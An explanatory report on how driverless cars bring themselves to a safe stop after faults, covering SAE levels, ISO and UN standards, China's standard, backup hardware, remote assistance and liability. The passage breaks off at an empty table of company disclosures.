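# Stopping a driverless car safely, and who is liable when it fails

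## Background: who drives, who runs the car, and what can go wrong

A driverless car is a motor vehicle in which an automated driving system, a combination of sensors, computers and software, does all of the driving while no human watches the road. The most common kind today is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers around a city. When a sensor fails or the software can't handle the road ahead, the system must bring the car to a stop in a reasonably safe place, and people outside the car may need to stop it, send it guidance or move it. The car may stop where stopping is dangerous, or drive on when it should have stopped. Several companies have usually contributed to the outcome, and courts and legislatures have to decide which of them is liable.

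Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization.

### The levels of automation

The J3016 standard sorts driving automation into six levels, and two terms are needed to understand them. A system's operating limits (in the standard, its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. These limits can be narrow, as in one of the standard's examples, a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The fallback is what a human or the system does when the system fails or leaves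 those limits.

| Level | Name in J3016 | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A human who is ready to take over | Limited |
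| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For lawyers, the important line is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, which SAE International calls "driver support", the human must supervise the system throughout and remains the driver even if they stop paying attention. From level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. Traffic law developed for human drivers, so somebody has to decide who, if anyone, takes the human's place at these levels.

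The levels also differ in who handles the fallback. At level 2 the driver has to take over at once, with or without a warning. At level 3 the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat takes control. That person need not watch the road but must be able to respond, much as people notice a ringing telephone without listening for it. Some level 3 systems can also stop the car themselves in favourable conditions, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside the lane, but they cannot guarantee it. At level 4 the system must be able to perform the whole fallback itself, so anyone on board is a passenger and can ignore a prompt to take over.

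A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car, so one car may have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 system for traffic jams. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it meant the feature to work, so an observer cannot establish the level by watching the car on the road. Tesla sells a system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and tells regulators that it is driver assistance. The law professors Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, call it an automated driving system "in aspiration but not in function". SAE International describes the levels as technical rather than legal, and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may mean something else in law.

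### A trip on which a sensor fails

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information it requests or suggests a path, while the car keeps doing the driving. For example, suppose a level 4 robotaxi is carrying one passenger. It is limited to the mapped streets of a single city, excluding freeways, and cannot operate in severe weather. It reaches roadworks that are missing from its map, finds no way through, and stops. It then sends a request to a control centre, where an employee looks at the camera images and marks a path around the cones. The car follows that path.

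A mile further on, a radar sensor fails. The system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead, so it begins its fallback: it turns on the hazard lights, slows down, and uses the remaining sensors to move to the shoulder and park. The driving between the failure and the standstill is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The system may keep the car at a low speed during the manoeuvre, and SAE International allows it to go outside its operating limits briefly. The manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International accepts that the car may stop in its lane of travel, but whether a stop in live traffic should count as a minimal risk condition is disputed.

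After the passenger gets out, the car still has to leave the shoulder. If the company has the equipment, an employee can steer and brake the car over a wireless link and take it back to the depot. During this remote driving, the employee makes the steering and speed decisions that the system made before.

Suppose the company has traced the fault to its software and wants every car in the fleet off the road, or a fire crew wants this car to stay where it is. Either would need a remote stop (popularly called a "kill switch"), which is a command from outside the car that makes it stop or prevents it from setting off. J3016 has no term for this. Its closest provision is that a level 4 system should bring the car to a minimal risk condition when a passenger or dispatcher requests one. The same passage lets the system delay when somebody asks it to disengage, because switching off the automated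 driving in the middle of a junction would be worse than carrying on for a few seconds.

After the same radar failure, a level 3 system would have issued a request to intervene, and the outcome would have depended on how quickly and how well the person in the driver's seat responded. At level 2, the driver should already have been watching.

The fallback starts only if the system detects that something is wrong. Under J3016, the system determines whether conditions such as faded lane markings or a burst of rain are serious enough to require it. The system can fail to recognize a problem even when every sensor is working. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from running driverless cars on freeways. Several of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around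 police cars that were holding back traffic. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. A regulator can restrict where driverless cars may operate overnight, as this ban did, without changing what the cars were designed to do.

Robotaxis run into unexpected problems on city streets. Smith and Wansley list robotaxis that fell into a construction pit, got stuck on a flooded road and parked illegally. As Waymo expands, its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

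### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo dominates the American market. It says it provides more than half a million rides a week, up from about 400,000 in February. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 US cities at the end of October, with 15 more to follow. Its fleet of roughly 4,000 vehicles is still small for a car business, but *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company also wants to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026.

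California accounts for most of the rides, about 357,000 a week in September, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The same data give an idea of how much human help the cars need. Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff assisted a car at 161,824 stops in California, about 1,760 a day, or 4 for every 100 rides.

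Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Smith and Wansley note that in an earlier Waymo study the company reported the data itself and the human baseline was debatable, but they do not doubt that the cars did better than humans in routine driving. The distance is still too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because at the US average of about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce only between three and four.

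Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Tesla has offered rides in Austin, Texas, since 2025, but in early 2026 its cars there generally still carried an employee who could intervene. The main Chinese companies are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu says it can build a robotaxi for less than $30,000, while the equipment on a Waymo may cost as much as $100,000. On freeways, Baidu has remote drivers take control when necessary. Chinese firms are also moving abroad. The Star reported in August that Pony.ai and the ride-hailing company Uber would deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

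### The parties

An inquiry into an ordinary crash starts with the drivers, who often own their cars. A Waymo ride in Austin involves more parties. A carmaker such as Jaguar or Zeekr builds the vehicle. Waymo develops the driving system, writing the software and adding sensors and computers to the vehicle in its own workshops. Passengers can hail the car only through Uber's app. Uber also cleans, repairs and stores the cars, while Waymo handles roadside assistance. The two companies therefore share the work of the operator, the firm that runs the cars as a service and supervises them. Remote assistants advise the car. An insurer may cover the fleet, although Smith and Wansley expect that some robotaxi companies will be large enough to carry the risk themselves.

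Little of this division between companies follows from the technology. In San Francisco, Waymo takes bookings through its own app, and Zoox even builds its own vehicle, so someone injured by a Zoox car may face a single company, while someone in Austin faces three. The technology does mean that every robotaxi in a fleet runs more or less the same software, so in a sense, as Smith and Wansley put it, they all have the same driver. A mistake in how that software stops a car is therefore likely to be in thousands of cars at once.

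A privately owned car has no operator. The owner usually insures it and buys it from a manufacturer, which often supplies the driving system too. At level 2, the person at the wheel is the driver. At level 3 that person becomes the human fallback, and at level 4 a passenger, but somebody still has to check that the car is fit to drive and decide to switch the system on. The operator's staff do this in a fleet, and the user does it in a private car. The boundary between fleets and private cars may blur, since Tesla has suggested selling automated cars to individuals who would then hire them out on a network that Tesla manages.

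A driverless truck has nobody on board to notice smoke or ask for a stop, and the likely victims of a bad stop are all outside the vehicle. J3016 gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daytime. The haulage company may own and dispatch the truck, while another firm supplies the driving system and the remote staff, and a customer owns the cargo.

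Police and fire crews have to deal with these vehicles even though they don't run them. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, advises that crews need direct access to the companies and need to know whether a person can drive the car, on the spot or remotely. The guide adds that if a car has no steering wheel, the best solution in an emergency may be to push it aside with a large vehicle.

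### Three kinds of responsibility

If the robotaxi with the failed radar had stopped in a traffic lane and a motorcyclist had run into it, the question "Who is responsible?" could mean three different things.

One question is who pays the traffic penalty when a driverless car breaks a road rule. Blocking a lane may break a rule even if nobody gets hurt, and the usual penalty is a fine or points on a driving licence. A driverless car has no licence holder at the wheel, so when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a police sobriety checkpoint, there was no driver to ticket.

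Under criminal law, the state punishes people, and in some countries companies, for serious wrongdoing. A prosecutor must usually prove that the accused acted with intent, recklessness or gross carelessness, which is difficult when dozens of engineers each had a small part in the decision that left the car in the lane.

Compensation is the money the motorcyclist receives for the injury. It does not depend on a conviction, and an insurer can pay it. A single crash can therefore end with a fine for the operator, a payment from its insurer and no criminal charge against anyone. Separately, a regulator can restrict a fleet, as California did in November, but this limits future driving and does not compensate anyone for past harm.

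Claims for compensation rest mainly on three legal ideas. One is negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The victim has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. An operator that ignored repeated warnings about a faulty radar, for example, would have difficulty defending a claim.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Some countries place it on a car's owner, on the grounds that whoever puts a dangerous machine on the road should pay when it injures someone.

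Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product's manufacture, design or warnings. The victim must still show that the product was defective, even though this liability is often described as strict, and the legal tests for a defect differ from place to place.

An insurer or operator that pays the motorcyclist may have recourse, a right to recover the money from another responsible party, such as the company that made the radar.

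## How a car brings itself to a safe stop

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, the automated driving system must determine which parts of the car still work, choose a stopping place it can reach with them, and get there without causing a crash. The best place depends on where the car is and what has failed. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a glossary entry from an EU-funded project, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, might stop immediately.

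### What triggers a fallback

The international standard on these manoeuvres is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), better known as ISO 23793-1. It covers light vehicles at levels 3 to 5 and gives three examples of events that can start a minimal risk manoeuvre:

- A component of the driving system or of the vehicle fails.
- A level 3 or level 4 system is at risk of leaving its operating limits.
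- The person in the driver's seat of a level 3 car does not respond to a request to intervene.

ISO left out methods for detecting failures because the industry does not generally agree on how to classify the many possible triggers. Two years earlier, *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a scheme that pairs each trigger with a suitable manoeuvre.

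Some stops that look like a fallback are ordinary driving, such as waiting for conditions to change while the car remains within its operating limits, or braking hard for a pedestrian. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, also does not count as a fallback a stop that a passenger orders with an emergency button, for example because of a fire in the cabin. This distinction matters because, under the ISO standard, a system that has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal driving by itself, so a false alarm can leave a working car in the road until a person intervenes.

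The rules on triggers are especially detailed for level 3. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the event that will end automated driving is predictable, such as the car's motorway exit, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. Roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a truck may come without notice, and the system must ask as soon as it detects them.

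The system also has to monitor the driver. It must ask the driver to take over if they unbuckle the seat belt or leave the seat for more than one second. The driver must also have passed at least two checks in the last 30 seconds to count as available, such as blinking, moving their head or touching the controls. Otherwise the system gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. It then has to wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre. If a driver lost consciousness just after passing the checks, the car might carry on for 55 seconds before beginning to stop. At 100 km/h it would cover about 1.5 kilometres in that time, with the system still driving normally.

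### Checking what still works

United Nations Regulation 157 requires the system to check itself continuously for failed parts and loss of sensing range. Dirt or age can shorten the distance at which a sensor reliably recognizes an object, even if the sensor still sends data. One check in the regulation is whether the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared range since the car started.

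After a fault, a car's options depend on which functions still work. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes the possible outcomes, from mildest to most serious. If backup parts can take over, the car may finish the trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. If it cannot finish but can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects, it should leave the traffic lane and park. If it can only make a controlled stop, it stops in its lane or along its current path.

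In the worst case, the automated driving system is itself incapacitated, for example because the main and backup power supplies have both failed, and the vehicle must stop without it. J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as separate from the minimal risk manoeuvre, because the vehicle, not the driving system, performs it. The consortium's examples of such incapacitation include a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. If an axle breaks, the driving system can still command a controlled stop, so that stop counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre, although it would look the same to anyone driving behind.

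Contradictory sensors are harder to handle than failed ones. If one sensor reports a clear lane and another reports an obstacle, the system can detect the conflict but may not be able to determine which sensor is right. The consortium recommends a controlled stop when several redundant sensors conflict on a large scale.

### Choosing where to stop

ISO 23793-1 divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The lane stops come in two types:

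- **Type 1, the straight stop.** The system brakes without steering the car along its lane. This needs the fewest working parts, but on a bend the car may drift out of the lane.
- **Type 2, the in-lane stop.** The system brakes and keeps the car in its lane, so it must be able to find the lane boundary from markings, crash barriers or a digital map.

These are the simplest manoeuvres, and the only ones for which this first part of the standard sets detailed requirements and tests. A shoulder stop is harder because the system must monitor the areas beside and behind the car, cross any lanes in between, and confirm that the shoulder is wide enough and empty. The standard also allows the type of stop to change during the manoeuvre, so a car heading for the shoulder could stop in its lane instead if a second sensor failed.

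According to ISO, the aim is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which is usually not the quickest. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules if that reduces the risk, and the standard gives the example of stopping in a lane.

A car may also be able to drive on to a safer place, such as a car park or its depot. Under ISO 23793-1, a system that can still do all of the driving does not need to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, so this trip would be normal operation. By contrast, UN experts have proposed guidance under which a fallback could end with the car leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

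Moving to the shoulder can endanger the traffic behind. Regulation 157 therefore bars the system from starting a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, with exceptions such as a shoulder that is about to end. The lane change should also not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². This limit and its related margins imply that a car that has slowed to 60 km/h needs a gap of about 29 metres to a vehicle approaching from behind at 100 km/h in the next lane, or about 67 metres if that vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h. A car that slows down too early may therefore not find a large enough gap to leave its lane, and the regulation suggests matching the speed of traffic in the lane it is about to enter.

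### Stopping distance and the danger of a live lane

Regulation 157 sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for braking during the manoeuvre, well below what a car can do in an emergency. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, and the stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) stops in about 96 metres (27.8² ÷ 8) and about 7 seconds.

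| Speed | Distance in a 10-second handover | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Braking time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 4.2 s | 202 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 6.9 s | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 9.0 s | 524 m |

The totals assume that the car keeps its speed during the handover, although the system may slow it down. Based on these totals, at 130 km/h the system must ask the driver to take over at least half a kilometre before a planned motorway exit.

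Gentle braking gives drivers behind time to react, but the stopped car is still a danger. A driver approaching it at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and also brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 138 metres to stop. A driver rounding a bend or following a truck may not see the car from that far away. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 25 of them have to stop or swerve around the car every minute.

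Driving on slowly may therefore be safer than stopping in the lane. At 60 km/h, the car could reach an exit one kilometre away in a minute. Traffic travelling at 100 km/h would approach it at a relative speed of 40 km/h, compared with 100 km/h if it had stopped. Because crash energy rises with the square of the relative speed, a rear-end collision would release only about a sixth as much energy. Driving on is safer only if the car can still steer and detect obstacles well enough. A car that has lost its forward sensors may hit something in that minute, so stopping in the lane may be the better choice even on a fast road.

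Pulling over can also be the wrong response. After hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, dragged the person as it moved towards the kerb.

### What happens once the car has stopped

Regulation 157 requires the car to turn on its hazard lights when it begins the stopping manoeuvre, switch to its indicators during a lane change, and turn the hazard lights back on afterwards. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking. Once the car has stopped, the automated system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot switch the system back on until they restart the car.

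A robotaxi has no driver to do any of this. ISO 23793-1 defines a separate state for a long standstill and procedures for resuming the trip, but someone outside the car usually has to find out what went wrong. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends holding the car still without relying on electrical power, since the fault that stopped the car may also drain its batteries.

A driverless car can wait on a quiet shoulder for hours without much danger, but in a tunnel the danger grows every minute. Some authorities have limited this wait. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide, reports that since October Shanghai has required companies to send staff to an immobilized driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes.

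### Backup hardware

In a conventional car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can usually still turn the wheel with more effort, and in most cars the brake pedal can still work the brakes if the electronics fail. A driver assistance system can therefore sound a warning and switch itself off after a fault, an approach engineers call fail-safe.

A driverless car's system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it continues to steer, brake and detect obstacles after a first fault, at least until the car has stopped, because switching off is unsafe when a moving car has no driver. A level 3 system also has to be fail-operational, because it must keep driving while it hands over to the driver and may then have to stop the car itself. *Functional Safety Concept of “Minimum Risk Maneuver” in Conditional Driving Automation* (Balakrishnan, 2022) proposes a fail-operational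 design for level 3 cars.

Such a design duplicates the functions the car needs in order to stop:

- **Braking:** two units, each able to slow the car without the other.
- **Steering:** two sets of electronics and motor windings, so that one can turn the wheels if the other fails.
- **Power:** a second battery with its own wiring, in case the main supply fails.
- **Computing:** a second computer that can take over at least the drive to a stopping place.

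The backup system can be less capable than the main one. A simple second computer with one camera may be enough to stop the car in its lane, but stopping on the shoulder requires sensors that cover the side and rear. The manufacturer's choice of how much backup to pay for therefore determines how good a stop the car can make after a fault.

The size of the backup battery is one such decision. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car whose main power fails in stop-and-go traffic and whose reserve runs out before the car can reach the side of the road. At a minimum, the consortium requires a car that can travel at about 120 km/h to always have enough power left to brake to a complete stop.

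#### Why two channels may not be enough

The benefit of duplication depends on whether the two sets of parts can fail together. Suppose a car has two independent channels, each of which can bring it to a stop, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. After one channel fails, the car needs 60 seconds, or 1/60 of an hour, to reach a stopping place. The car loses control only if the other channel fails within that minute. Since either channel may fail first, the rate is:

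2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1/60 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour

If the two channels failed independently, a double failure would occur about once in 300 billion hours. However, the channels are never entirely independent. Water may reach both, a faulty connector may serve both, or both computers may contain the same software error. If 1 per cent of failures disable both channels, these shared failures occur at a rate of 1 per cent of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 30,000 times the rate of independent double failures.

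ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that defeat its most critical safety goals. The shared failures in the example occur at ten times that rate. The comparison is rough because the standard covers shared causes largely in a separate analysis.

Even at these low rates, a large fleet would have failures. A fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would drive roughly 22 million hours a year if each car worked 15 hours a day. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a car in that fleet would lose both channels about twice a year. At 10⁻⁸, this would happen about once in five years. If each car had a single channel, a car would lose its only channel more than 200 times a year.

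The calculation also assumes that the system detects a dead backup immediately. If backup faults were found only by a test every 5,000 hours, the backup would have, on average, a 2.5 per cent chance of already being dead when the main channel failed. The car would then lose both channels at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if no single failure ever disabled both. Continuous self-checks are therefore as important as the second channel.

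Separate cable routes, different suppliers and independently written software reduce shared failures but cost more. Duplicate hardware doesn't help when every part works but the software misinterprets the road. If two working computers both identify a closed lane as open, the car will drive into it. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind.

### What the rules require

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original text limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only for a system that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A slower system may stop in its lane, which makes sense in a traffic jam because the cars behind are also slow.

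When the system signals the driver to take over, it must make the warning more urgent within 4 seconds and include a vibration or similar signal. After a severe failure, it can skip the 10-second wait. The system may briefly brake harder than the 4 m/s² limit to rouse the driver or when a severe failure leaves no alternative. The car must stop in the area that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, but the regulation does not require this area to be outside the traffic lane.

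#### The 2026 UN rules

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of level 3 feature. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving systems in general, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle cybersecurity, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the rules come in two forms. Countries can write the global technical regulation into their own laws, while UN Regulation 185 sets the same technical requirements for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals.

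Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

The new rules distinguish features that need a human ready to take over from those that do not. If that human is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' counterpart to the minimal risk condition. A system without a human fallback must do so on its own. According to the proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation specifies when the car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples of acceptable places include the traffic lane.

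This follows from the regulation's overall approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that fixed tests with pass marks play a smaller part than in Regulation 157. Authorities rely more on monitoring cars in service and on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case can cover situations that no test designer thought of, such as a tunnel or a flooded street, but two manufacturers may persuade two authorities that quite different stops are acceptable.

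The experts who drafted the rules have not settled all the details. In April 2026, SAE International objected to a passage in the guidance that implied a lower standard for systems without a human fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE's position is that either kind of system, after leaving its operating limits, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. ISO 23793-1 is more permissive about whether the location must comply with traffic rules. The UN group later dropped an explanation of how the two kinds of system would differ, because it had not fully explored the matter. In November, seven members, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed a plan for draft amendments in 2028 and 2029.

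#### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It will apply from 1 July 2027 and replace a recommended standard from 2024. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The industry ministry says the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN's global technical regulation and adds more detailed national ones.

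Manufacturers must maintain a safety file, which inspectors review, and the cars must pass confirmation tests. Level 3 systems must also monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026). TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance.

The ministry's draft of February 2026 was more specific than the UN rules about where the car should stop. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that if the driver did not respond, a level 3 system would have to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" that could move the car to a place where it did not hinder traffic and stop it there. This would require more of a level 3 car in a traffic jam than Regulation 157 does.

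### Whether a stop in a live lane should count

Under J3016's definition, the minimal risk condition can vary with the failure, the operating limits and the road conditions, so a stop in a traffic lane can qualify. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, argues in an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society that the definition needs a minimum standard.

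His main objection is that the definition is circular. Level 4 requires a system to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, but if that condition is only the best state a given system can reach, every system meets the requirement by definition. A car that can only brake in its lane would then qualify as level 4, although it has long been the standard example of level 3.

Smith would replace the single term "minimal risk condition" with two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach with the parts of its driving system that still work. The expected minimal risk condition is the state that a fully working driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. The minimum requirement for the expected condition is that the car should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road or a fault outside the driving system prevents it.

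Smith's examples show when the two conditions differ. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect driving system could not reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets the expectation. The same is true when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. If the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, stopping in the lane may still be the safest thing it can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder. Smith would count this stop as a failure of the driving system, without necessarily blaming anyone.

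The argument for a flexible definition starts with the many different things that can go wrong. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium insists that a stop in the car's path must count as a valid minimal risk condition in the circumstances it lists. Smith would agree in many of these, such as a broken axle, a flooded road or a sudden whiteout. They disagree about faults within the driving system, such as sensors that give conflicting readings. The city shuttle that halts when its front lidar breaks would also fail Smith's minimum standard, even if no sensible engineer would want it to keep moving.

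A minimum standard also requires a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which Smith concedes is difficult to draw. A brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes, might belong to either, especially in a car designed for automation from the start. The consortium's car that runs out of reserve power in a traffic jam is another hard case, because traffic kept it from the roadside but a larger battery might have got it there. Smith would set the standard without allowing for the weak battery, since a poor design should not lower what is expected of it.

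Under Smith's proposal, a damaged system should still choose the safest stop available to it, even if that stop falls below the floor and is recorded as a failure. If regulators penalized every such stop, however, designers could have an incentive to send cars with impaired sensors across traffic to avoid a recorded failure. Smith still has the stronger argument about definitions. A system needs flexibility when it chooses a manoeuvre, but a definition that no system can fail to meet cannot separate level 4 from level 3.

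Smith regrets in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that J3016 may soon replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", the term in the UN rules. "Minimal" suggests that the risk is as low as it can be, whereas "mitigated" suggests only that it is lower than it was. The new term describes a stop in a traffic lane more accurately, but it makes it harder to read a minimum level of safety into the definition.

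The lack of a minimum standard also affects what regulators learn. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. In an April proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, and that the rules do not define an unsafe place. When Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco, Smith repeated his view that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3.

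## Remote human help, and what happens when it runs out

Whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane counts as level 4 depends partly on what it does while waiting for a human to answer. Much of the public detail about remote assistance comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks, compares the company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

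### How a car asks for help

Waymo's letter describes a request that goes through roughly these steps:

1. The driving system meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed with confidence, as an extra check.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant who has passed a test for that kind of question. An easy question is whether the cabin is empty or clean. A harder one is how to get around an obstacle.
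3. The assistant looks at the situation and sends back an answer.
4. The driving system compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back into the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

When a Waymo car needs help, it sends a request to a remote human helper, and the exchange takes seconds on average. Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car in case it gets into trouble.

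Companies show their remote assistants different information. Zoox shows its staff what the driving system sees and hears and what it intends to do next. Motional, a robotaxi developer with a control centre in Las Vegas, shows them feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but not from the cabin. A Motional car also sends its own plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Human help also provides training data, and the situations that require it change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now.

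All seven companies say their cars can reject advice. In Waymo's example, a remote assistant suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the assistant again suggested merging, and the car merged.

Companies differ most in what their vehicles do while waiting for a remote assistant. Waymo's system keeps making its own decisions and resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant replies. A Motional car typically makes a controlled stop or drives very slowly. If no one responds to an Aurora truck, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter gives no limit on how long a car may stand in a lane before it stops waiting for an answer and parks. Knowing that limit would help settle whether Smith is right to doubt the system's level of automation.

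### Remote driving and signal delay

Remote driving makes much heavier demands on the connection, because the car keeps moving while the camera image reaches the human, the human reacts, and the command travels back. Motional, which does not drive its cars remotely, reports a delay of about 300 milliseconds from car to control centre and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. With those delays, a remotely driven car would cover about 5 metres at 30 mph, 1.7 metres at 10 mph, and 34 centimetres at 2 mph during the two transmissions. It would travel further while the human reacts.

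*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A remote assistant can take several seconds to mark a path around traffic cones, provided that the driving system checks the path against current road conditions when it arrives. A remote driver cannot take that long, and if the link breaks, the car has no driver until the onboard system takes over.

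Tesla is the only one of the seven that told Markey it allows remote driving. Its assistants normally give advice, change the car's path or send short commands, such as a nudge forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they may steer and brake the car directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they may not exceed 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets an employee move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a fire crew.

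Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with the figures that companies later gave to Markey's staff. Delays are one-way.

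| Company | Where the assistants work | Signal delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
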